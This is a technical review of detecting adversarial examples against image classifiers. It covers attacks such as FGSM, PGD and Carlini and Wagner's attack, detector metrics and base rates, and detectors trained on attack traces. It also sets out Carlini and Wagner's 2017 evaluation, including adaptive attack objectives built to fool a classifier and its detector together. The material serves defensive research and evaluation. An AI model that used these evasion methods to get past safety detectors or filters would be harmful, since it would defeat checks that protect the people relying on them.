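# Detecting adversarial examples: from traces of known attacks to models of normal network behaviour

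## Adversarial examples and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixels of a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "airplane". People typically don't notice the change to the picture. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks of this kind to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing the text of e-mails. The term "adversarial example" came about ten years later, with work on deep neural networks.

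One response to adversarial examples is to train the classifier to classify them correctly, and the other is to detect them. A detector is a program that examines each input and flags suspicious ones, so that a system can refuse them before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. The target classifier is the network that the detector protects, and a clean input is one that no attacker has altered.

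### The definition, and a panda

Let f be the target classifier and x a clean input that f labels correctly. In the formulation of Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the change, and a budget is only meaningful if the norm is specified. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. Turning one black pixel white is a tiny change in L0 but the largest possible one in L∞. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Instead of a success rate under a fixed budget, some papers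 report the average size of the smallest change that works.

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every pixel value of a photograph by .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (recounted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

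They explain why such a small change suffices by considering a unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the shifts push the sum the same way, and it moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays fixed while n grows with the size of the picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a shift of .007 in each moves the sum by about 1,050 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its expected effect on the sum is zero.

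The wrong answers also tend to come with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, using a budget of .1. Their network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. A system that only rejected low-confidence answers would have let most of these through.

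The importance of keeping the change small is debatable. Serban and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody is watching a classifier's inputs, and that a person who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign. But the size of the change does matter for detection. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) note in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that a larger change may make an attack both more likely to succeed and easier to detect.

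### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the procedure behind the panda. It computes how the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, responds to each pixel, and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. It takes a single step, and its inventors meant it to be fast. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, as *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes it, projects the result back into the allowed region around x whenever it strays outside. It usually begins from a random point in that region.

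Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for a small change that works. In its L2 version, with t as the label the attacker wants, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's score for label i before the network turns scores into probabilities. The distance term keeps the altered picture close to the original. The term ℓ falls as the target label's score rises relative to the highest score among the other labels, and stops falling once the target's score is higher by κ. A larger κ therefore makes the classifier more confident in its mistakes. The attacker finds the constant c by binary search.

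AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks in a fixed order and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. They include Auto-PGD, which adapts its own step size, and Square Attack, which tries changes to randomly placed square patches without using gradients; Aldahdooh and colleagues describe both. Standard AutoAttack targets only the classifier, so running it unmodified against a classifier with a detector tests only an attacker who ignores the detector.

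### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector consists of a function that gives every input a score and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. For example, Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector in 2017 that relies on dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt it by running each input through the network 30 times with different units off. The score is the variance of the 30 outputs, summed over the labels, so it is zero if the outputs all agree and grows as they scatter. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold at 0.02. The detector then flagged fewer than 1% of clean images and 96% of the adversarial images made with FGSM and with JSMA, another early attack, which changes only a few pixels. It flagged 75%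 of the examples made with their own stronger attack.

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial examples it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many papers compute the detection rate only on successful adversarial examples, meaning those that fool the classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues define it this way.

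Accuracy alone hides the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner warn against it using the example of a detector that is right 60% of the time. On a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, such a detector might catch a fifth of the attacks and flag no clean inputs, or it might catch every attack but also flag four-fifths of the clean inputs, which would make it useless. They recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

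Choosing such an operating point takes only clean data. The designer scores clean inputs that were not used in training and sets the threshold so that the desired share of them scores above it. This share varies in recent work. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, uses a target of 2%, while *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses 5%. The FPR on new inputs will rarely match the target exactly, so *PASA* (2024) compares each detector's target FPR with its measured FPR on test images.

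AUC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean input, so 50% is chance. It can mislead anyone who has to choose a single threshold. For example, one detector might give half of all attacks higher scores than any clean input, and give the rest the same distribution of scores as clean inputs. Another might give every attack a score above three quarters of the clean inputs and below the remaining quarter. Both have an AUC of 75%, but at an FPR of 5% the first catches 52.5% of attacks and the second catches none.

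Detection rate and AUC measure only the detector, while robust accuracy at a fixed FPR measures the detector and classifier together. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags or the classifier still labels correctly, with the detector's threshold set to give a stated FPR. If an attacker alters 1,000 images, the classifier still labels 200 correctly, and the detector flags 600 of the other 800, the detection rate is 75% and the robust accuracy is 80%. The attack succeeds on the remaining 200 images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a related measure, end-to-end accuracy, which counts clean inputs that pass the detector and are labelled correctly, plus adversarial inputs that the detector blocks. End-to-end accuracy depends on the proportion of clean inputs in the test set, which makes it harder to compare across papers.

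### How many alarms are real

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls as attacks become rarer, while FPR, detection rate and AUC stay the same. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which one in 10,000 is adversarial, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. With an FPR of 1%, precision would still be just under 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one clean input in 10,500.

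A detector with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 95% on a test set that is half adversarial, like the one in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, under the name of the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) returns to it and argues that there is still no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, reported far more false alarms than expected and concluded that it was better to accept them and have human analysts sift through the results. That may suit a security team, but it would not help a car that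 has to decide at once whether to trust its reading of a road sign.

The base rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. Nobody has a good estimate for most uses of image classifiers, and an attacker who submits thousands of attempts will raise the rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against faked audio and video, proposes reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests running checks only at high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of inputs.

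### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the classifier and of the detector can vary independently. Researchers testing detectors usually assume the attacker has full access to the classifier and vary how much the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner adopted this scale of attacker knowledge from Battista Biggio and colleagues, and their 2017 test of ten detectors made it standard.

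The least informed attacker has the target classifier but does not know that a detector exists. An attack made under these conditions is called oblivious. A better-informed attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and submit them to the real system. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one model to another. The most informed attacker has every parameter of both the classifier and the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

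If an oblivious attack already gets past a detector, there is little point in testing better-informed ones. A detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it should also withstand one with partial knowledge, provided that the tester's attack was good. However, Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way of including the detector in the attack often made a defence look stronger than it was.

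Miller and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to test a detector against an attacker who knows it fully. They argue that an attacker can learn a classifier by sending it queries and recording the labels, but may have no way to query a detector. This seems right for a detector that works silently. But if a service visibly refuses the inputs it flags, the attacker learns something from every refusal. An attacker with a substitute needs no queries at all. Current practice leans towards the stricter test. *Learning to Verify*, for example, optimises each attack against the score of the detector being tested.

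### Learning attacks or learning normal behaviour

The score can come from two kinds of learning. In two-class learning, the designer uses one or more known attacks to make adversarial examples from clean inputs, then trains a second classifier, called an attack-trained detector, to tell the two groups apart. The detector learns attack traces (often called artifacts), which are regularities that a particular way of making adversarial examples leaves in the pixels or in the activations, the numbers that a layer of the target classifier outputs. Training on adversarial examples is an advantage, but an attacker may use a method that leaves different traces.

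Anomaly detectors learn only from clean inputs. They learn how these inputs look, or how the target classifier behaves on them, and flag departures. Miller and colleagues further divide these detectors by whether they have an explicit null hypothesis, meaning a statistical model of the data when there is no attack. Detectors without one may reject an input when the classifier's top probability is low, or compress and reconstruct the picture and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. A detector with one might fit, for each label, a probability distribution over the activations that clean inputs of that label produce. When the classifier calls a new picture a cat, the detector computes how probable the picture's activations would be for a clean picture of a cat, and raises an alarm if that probability is too low.

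This gives the score a definite meaning and does not commit the designer to a particular attack. However, it assumes that an attack will make the measured quantities improbable, and an attacker who knows those quantities can try to prevent this.

The two kinds of detector are not always distinct in practice. Many detectors that learn from clean data have settings, such as which layers to use, that designers have often chosen by seeing what works on a set of attacks. Miller and colleagues object that such a method is supervised. The objection seems fair, because a detector is a clean-data detector only if no adversarial example influenced any part of it. Detectors of both kinds that use activations also depend on the backbone, the architecture that produces them. A ResNet and a vision transformer, two common designs, produce different activations for the same picture.

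### Unfamiliar inputs

Not every abnormal input is an attack. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (2020) separates intentional anomalies, which an attacker designs against a particular model, from unintentional ones, which do not depend on the model. A handwritten letter is an unintentional anomaly for a classifier of handwritten digits. None of the classifier's labels is correct for it, so discarding the input is sensible. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they come from a different source than the training data. The altered panda, however, is still a picture of a panda, so it has a correct label. It is adversarial because of its effect on GoogLeNet.

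A high detection rate on unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch adversarial ones, and vice versa. Unfamiliar inputs can also raise the FPR. The handwritten letter counts as a clean input because no attacker altered it, so a detector that flags it raises a false alarm, even though the classifier's answer was worthless. An FPR measured on test images that resemble the training data leaves out such alarms, so a detector that meets its 5% target in the laboratory may well exceed it wherever people submit pictures that the classifier's designers never expected.

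## Detectors trained on examples of known attacks

Several research groups published detectors in the first months of 2017, many of them trained on examples of known attacks. These differed mainly in where they looked for traces of an attack.

### A test for batches and an extra class

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues (2017) began with groups of inputs. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of data lie, to test whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as clean data. MMD needs a kernel k, a function that returns a larger number the more alike two inputs are. For a clean set X and a suspect set Y,

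MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y),

where x and x′ are members of X, and y and y′ are members of Y. If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs resemble members of the other set as much as members of their own, and the sum is close to zero. To find out whether a value is too large to be chance, a tester can pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a value as large.

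The test gives one answer for the whole batch, so it can't identify which picture was altered, and one altered picture among thousands of clean ones barely changes the averages. Grosse and colleagues therefore also trained the classifier to put adversarial examples in an additional class, so that a digit classifier has eleven classes instead of ten. *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019) mentions a similar scheme by Hosseini and colleagues, who called the extra class the NULL class. Both schemes require retraining the classifier, which may change its answers on clean pictures.

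### A separate network

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a second network to detect adversarial images, without changing the original classifier. They used the classifier to make an adversarial version of every training image, then trained the detector on the raw pixels of both sets of images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the detector correctly classified at least 99% of clean test images and practically all adversarial ones.

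Gong and colleagues then attacked the detector itself, using a gradient-sign step computed from its own loss. The step failed to disguise the adversarial images, all of which the detector still flagged, but it made the detector label almost every clean image as adversarial. They took this as a sign of robustness, but the one-sided result suggests that the step probably added more of the marks the attacker wanted to hide, because it was itself a gradient-sign step.

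A detector trained on one attack can fail when the attack changes. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images altered with FGSM at a budget of 0.03. It flagged 99.97% of adversarial images at that budget and all of them at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. A detector trained on FGSM images also did poorly on images made with JSMA, which changes one pixel at a time, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of the two brought accuracy back above 99% on both. In their tests, the detector was always either nearly perfect or nearly useless on adversarial images.

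Their explanation is that clean and adversarial images are in effect two different datasets, even though they look similar, and that each way of making adversarial examples may produce a different dataset. They compare the distance between FGSM images and JSMA images to the distance between CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 would not be expected to recognise the digits in SVHN.

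### A subnetwork inside the classifier

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, moved the detector inside the target classifier. Their detector is a small network that branches off one of the classifier's layers, takes that layer's activations as input, and returns a probability that the image is adversarial. They first trained the classifier as usual and made one adversarial example for every training image. They then froze the classifier's weights and trained only the branch, so the classifier's predictions did not change.

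For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer ResNet that labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly, and the detector trained on 45,000 images and their altered counterparts. Metzen and colleagues used five attacks: FGSM, two iterative versions of it (similar to PGD) that take ten steps under an L∞ or L2 limit on the change, and the L∞ and L2 versions of DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image just past the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats this until the label changes. Because it stops at that point, its changes tend to be small.

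Metzen and colleagues call an oblivious attacker a static adversary. Against static adversaries, their detector was more than 80% accurate whenever the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and more than 90% accurate whenever the attack reduced it to below 10%. The test sets were half clean and half adversarial, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Metzen and colleagues report only accuracy, so the false positive rate is unknown.

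For FGSM and the iterative attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the network has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the full spatial resolution of the image. DeepFool images were easiest to detect from a later layer.

Metzen and colleagues found a milder version of Gong's result when they varied how large the adversarial changes could be. Detectors trained on small changes also caught larger ones reasonably well, but detectors trained on large changes did badly on small ones. A detector trained on the iterative attacks also worked on FGSM, while one trained on FGSM did not work well on the iterative attacks. They summarize that detectors transfer between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

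They repeated the tests with a different classifier, VGG16, on photographs of ten classes from ImageNet, a large image collection. The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent, with a column for each attack used in training and a row for each attack used in testing.

| Tested on | FGSM | Iterative L∞ | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 88 | 63 | 84 | 89 |
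| Iterative L∞ | 84 | 87 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Iterative L2 | 66 | 74 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| DeepFool L2 | 61 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| DeepFool L∞ | 80 | 83 | 69 | 83 | 91 |

Here the detectors trained on DeepFool did well on every attack, scoring between 81% and 91%, although they had transferred poorly on CIFAR-10. The two experiments used different images and classifiers and attached the detectors at different points, so it's hard to say what caused the reversal. But it means that a ranking of attacks by how well their detectors transfer may not hold in other settings.

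An attack can be detectable even when a detector trained on it fails. On ImageNet, a detector trained on the iterative L2 attack at a budget of 400 did no better than chance, but one trained on the same attack at a budget of 1,200 detected the images made at 400 with 78% accuracy. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the subtler images, but the first detector hadn't learned to use it.

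Metzen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which they call a dynamic adversary. At each step the attacker follows two gradients:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇ J_cls) + σ · sign(∇ J_det) ] ).

J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". Raising both makes the classifier wrong and lowers the probability that the detector gives to "adversarial". Clip keeps the image within the budget, α is the step size, and σ balances the two losses. The attacker ignores the detector when σ = 0 and targets only the detector when σ = 1. In the second case the attacker can evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged, so Metzen and colleagues counted only images that the classifier got wrong.

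With changes of at most one brightness level out of 255, and σ at .3 or .4, the attack reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance while keeping the classifier's below 30%. The researchers responded with dynamic adversary training, which computes new attacks against the current detector for each batch of training images. It draws σ at random, so the detector never trains twice on the same altered image. They had worried that training would oscillate as the attack and detector adapted to each other, but it settled without much tuning. The hardened detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ, though only against the kind of attack it had trained on, and other researchers soon bypassed it.

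### Reading the dense layers

Sperl and colleagues presented dense-layer analysis (DLA) two years later. In a dense layer, every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer; image classifiers usually have one or more dense layers near the output. DLA joins the raw activations of all the dense layers into one sequence and passes it to a second network, the alarm model. Feinman's 2017 detector, by contrast, first condensed the activations into a density estimate and a measure of uncertainty.

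The alarm model is trained on the activation sequences that the target classifier produces for clean training images and for adversarial versions of them. Sperl and colleagues made the adversarial versions with FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, DeepFool, PGD and the related BIM, and trained a separate alarm model for each. They trained a sixth on transfer attacks, which use images made to fool a different network, and a seventh on everything together. They recommend using only adversarial images that fool the classifier, and spreading the wrong labels evenly.

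They score the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On MNIST each alarm model scored at least .975 on its own attack. On CIFAR-10 the scores ranged from .727, for Carlini and Wagner's attack, to .855. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of .667 on a test set that is half adversarial, so .727 is only a small improvement. The mean false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 22%, which few services could tolerate.

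Sperl and colleagues hoped that DLA would detect attacks that had not yet been invented, but the evidence is mixed. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the average F1 of six alarm models was .802 for FGSM images but only .504 for images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Sperl and colleagues acknowledge that only the alarm model built for that attack could detect it. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, an alarm model trained on all the attacks together averaged .763 across them, better than any of the specialised models, but it scored .771 on FGSM, where the FGSM model had scored .847. In their own test, an attacker who knew DLA in full still succeeded most of the time, but with larger changes to the picture.

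### What an attack trace is

All these detectors depend on attack traces, so the term deserves an exact definition. Take a classifier f, a source of clean inputs x, and an attack with its settings, which turns each x into an altered x′. Let g be some measurement on an input, such as its pixels or the activations of one layer. An attack trace is a yes-or-no test T on that measurement for which

Pr[ T(g(x′)) = yes ] − Pr[ T(g(x)) = yes ]

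is well above zero. The difference is the detection rate minus the false positive rate of a detector that applies T. Nothing in the definition promises that the same test will work for another attack, another budget or another classifier.

*Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) detects attacks from a simple trace they leave in the units of a ResNet-50. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, so it is either on or off for a given image. The method selects the units that are on for most original images and off for most adversarial ones, and the units that do the reverse. It classifies a new image as an original if at least half of the selected units are in their usual state for originals.

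It is less clear whether a trace is a property of the attack or of the classifier, but Gong's results suggest the attack. A detector that takes raw pixels can pick up FGSM's uniform shifts without any access to the classifier. It learns to recognise FGSM whether or not the attack works. On SVHN, the classifier still labelled 24.5% of the FGSM images correctly, so those images were not adversarial examples, yet the detector flagged practically all of them.

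Traces in activations behave differently, as two control experiments by Sperl et al. show. In one, they added random noise to clean images, in the same amount as the attack had added, and mixed these into the clean set. For FGSM on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the F1 score fell only from .815 to .791, so the alarm model was not simply reacting to distortion. In the other, they trained an alarm model on clean images that the classifier got wrong, and it failed to detect them. Misclassification alone therefore does not seem to produce the traces either. This leaves changes chosen by following the classifier's gradients as the remaining explanation.

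Metzen and colleagues offer a reason for this, based on Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin's view that strong adversarial examples arise where the classifier's boundary between two labels runs close to the data and nearly parallel to it. If so, a detector can look for inputs that have moved away from ordinary data towards a nearby boundary. But there are usually many small changes that would move a picture across the boundary, and a detector can learn to spot them only if the attack chooses among them consistently. Metzen and colleagues therefore suggest that attackers could make their attacks harder to detect by randomising the choice.

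A trace is probably best described as a product of both the attack and the classifier, and how much each contributes depends on what is measured. The trace in the pixels of an FGSM image comes almost entirely from the attack. In activations, the classifier's contribution cannot be separated out, because the classifier produces the activations.

A detector trained on known attacks also depends on the clean examples in its training data. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a particle physics detector that was trained on clean and adversarial simulated collisions, then run on real recordings. Even at strict thresholds, about 80% of clean events passed. But the detector flagged some unaltered real events, and the paper concludes that real events cannot all be assumed to behave like simulated ones.

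### Two recent detectors

Researchers still build attack-trained detectors, and recent ones transfer between attacks far better than Gong's did. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each picture to 51 numbers without using the target classifier. Nine describe how the picture's detail is spread over coarse and fine scales, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, two measure edges and texture, and the last is an MMD score against a set of normal images. A small conventional classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then decides whether the picture is adversarial.

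When Yang and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same attack, accuracy ranged from 97.80% to 99.85%. They then trained on one attack and tested on another, using FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images based on ImageNet. The lowest accuracy was 86.17%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC was still 99.19%, so it ranked adversarial images above clean ones almost perfectly, and most of its errors must have come from a badly placed threshold. A designer could correct the threshold with a few examples of the new attack, but would first have to know about the attack.

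Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. Yang and colleagues say they kept DAmageNet out of training, yet their results table includes detectors trained on it. They also offer a proof that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable in their 51 numbers. But they show only that a plane can separate one clean image from its own altered copy, which is true of any two distinct points, and not that a single plane works for all images. Their main text has no test against an attacker who knows the detector.

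*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) describes a detector that protects CLIP-style models. Such a model turns images and text into vectors in a shared space and labels an image by finding the most similar text, for example "a photo of a ship". The detector compares the image with 70 general prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, which are unrelated to the labels. It condenses the 70 similarities into a profile of 43 numbers that record, among other things, which categories respond, whether related prompts respond alike, how far the response is from the average for clean images, and how much it changes when the image is slightly moved or blurred. A small network trained on clean and adversarial profiles computes the score.

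Training a separate detector for each attack gave AUCs of 91.04% to 99.95% across three image datasets, three backbones and five attacks. A detector trained only on PGD scored between 90.13% and 99.81% on the other four attacks. Two of these are close relatives of PGD: MI-FGSM is an iterative gradient-sign attack with momentum, and AutoAttack includes a version of PGD. The harder cases are Carlini and Wagner's attack and Flow, which fools the classifier by warping the image instead of changing its colours. The PGD-trained detector scored between 90.13% and 98.71% on these two, so it had learned something not specific to PGD. However, PGD, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack all used the same budget in these tests (0.04 on CIFAR-10), and Gong's detector had failed when the budget shrank.

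A much simpler detector uses only the probability that the model gives its top label. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with the ViT-B/16 backbone, it beat the response profiles on four of the five attacks, with AUCs above 99%. On STL-10, another photograph collection, it scored only 58% to 74% against Carlini and Wagner's attack, while the profiles scored above 97%. The profiles are more dependable, but they may do well on some datasets partly because even a crude measurement can detect the attacks.

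Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks that take the detector into account. The detector's AUC, averaged over PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and Flow, was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. When the attacks ignored the detector, the averages for the same three attacks on the same type of backbone were 99.5% and 98.6%. The paper does not describe the adaptive attack in detail. A better one could only lower the two adaptive-attack AUCs, so they are best read as upper limits.

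## The 2017 test of ten detectors against attackers who know them

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, including those of Grosse, Gong and Metzen. The methods came from the first seven papers released on the subject.

Three of the methods train a network to recognise attacks: Grosse's additional class, Gong's separate network and Metzen's branch inside the classifier. Three others use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, starting with those that account for the most variation among the training images. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel flag images in which the last patterns have unusual weights. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues classify the image from only the first few patterns. Xin Li and Fuxin Li apply PCA to the activations of the classifier's convolutional layers and pass the results through a series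 of simple classifiers, any of which can reject the image.

Two methods compare distributions. Grosse's MMD test does this for batches, and a density estimate by Feinman and colleagues measures how close an image's activations lie to those of training images with the same label. The remaining two disturb the classifier's computation, with dropout (Feinman's other detector) or by blurring the image slightly (Li and Li's other method). Blurring and Bhagoji's method are meant only to make the classifier's answer harder to change. They flag nothing, so they are not detectors in the usual sense.

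Carlini and Wagner ran the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with classifiers that labelled 99.4% and 91.5% of clean test images correctly. They simulated the oblivious attacker by running their own L2 attack on the classifier alone, and the attacker with full knowledge by writing a new objective for each defence. To simulate the attacker who knows only the type of defence, they split the training data in half, trained one copy of the defence on each half, attacked one copy, and tested the resulting images on the other. They measured each defence mainly by how much it increased the average change an attack had to make to an image. Without any defence, the average L2 change was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

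### What an adaptive attack optimises

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack has to come after the designers have completely specified their defence. If they then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

The attack combines its two goals, a wrong label and a low detector score, in a single objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · [ ℓ_cls(x′) + ℓ_det(x′) ].

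The term ℓ_cls falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. The term ℓ_det is positive when the detector would flag the image and zero otherwise. The constant c weighs these two goals against the size of the change. Because ℓ_det stops at zero, the attacker gains nothing by making an image look more normal than the threshold requires.

With a fixed perturbation budget, the attacker can instead maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · s(x′) over all images within ε of the original, where L is the classifier's loss, s is the detector's score and λ sets the balance between them. *USAD* (2026), a detector that examines images in groups, uses an objective of this form in its adaptive test. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving detectors from one network to another, also uses attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector in its final evaluation.

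The idea is older than detectors for image classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that recognise malicious PDF files. They pointed out that an attacker who only lowers the classifier's score may end up with a file unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier's behaviour is hard to predict. They therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files, measured by the estimated density of those files around the altered one. Feinman's detector applies a similar density estimate to activations, so an attacker who adds the term for those activations pushes the image towards passing the detector.

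### The results

The last column of the table shows how much larger the average change had to be for an attacker with full knowledge. A dash means that Carlini and Wagner reported no such test.

| Idea | Method | Oblivious attack | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | Grosse, additional class | MNIST: 98.5% caught. CIFAR-10: 70% caught at 40% FPR | MNIST: 10% larger. CIFAR-10: under 5% |
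| | Gong, separate network | MNIST: 98% caught. CIFAR-10: as for Grosse | MNIST: 13% larger. CIFAR-10: under 5% |
| | Metzen, branch | CIFAR-10: 81% caught at 28% FPR | CIFAR-10: 34% larger |
| PCA | Hendrycks and Gimpel, pixels | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evaded, no figure given |
| | Bhagoji, first patterns only | – | MNIST: easier to fool than an undefended convolutional network |
| | Li and Li, activations | First stage: 62% caught at 37% FPR on MNIST, 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10 | – |
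| Distributions | Grosse, MMD | Misses 100 MNIST images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | – |
| | Feinman, density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 86% larger |
| Disturbance | Feinman, dropout | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 80% larger. CIFAR-10: about 5 times as large |
| | Li and Li, blur | MNIST: 80% no longer misclassified | No larger |

Carlini and Wagner say that six of the ten were significantly less effective against an oblivious attacker than people had believed. They don't name the six, but their results make some failures clear. The MMD test could not tell adversarial images from clean ones on either dataset. In Li and Li's series of simple classifiers, any one classifier can reject an image, so false alarms add up. The series flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Feinman's density estimate failed on CIFAR-10 because the adversarial image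 had a higher density than the original 80% of the time.

Bhagoji's method looks much better when it is compared only with fully connected networks. The most robust version, which kept 25 patterns, took nearly three times as large a change to fool as the version that kept all 784. But both versions were simple fully connected networks, and almost any ordinary convolutional network was harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner found that adding the same PCA step to a convolutional network made no difference to its robustness.

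### Detectors that are themselves neural networks

The least effective defences in the study used a second neural network, or additional layers, to recognise attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack on Gong's detector shows why. They merged the classifier and the detector into one function with eleven labels. The eleventh, "adversarial", scores highest whenever the detector would raise an alarm, and otherwise the classifier's label scores highest. The merged function is like any other image classifier, so an existing attack works on it if the attacker targets one of the ten real labels. The detector adds one more condition to a search over 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker can use the detector's gradient to find changes that satisfy it.

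When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Metzen's detector, it caught 99% of images made with FGSM or JSMA. It caught 81% of images made with their own attack, which did not yet try to evade the detector, and flagged 28% of clean images. They found the detector very difficult to train, so a better-trained copy might have done somewhat better. An attacker who knew the detector had to change images by an average of 0.227 instead of 0.169, and people still could not tell the altered images from the originals.

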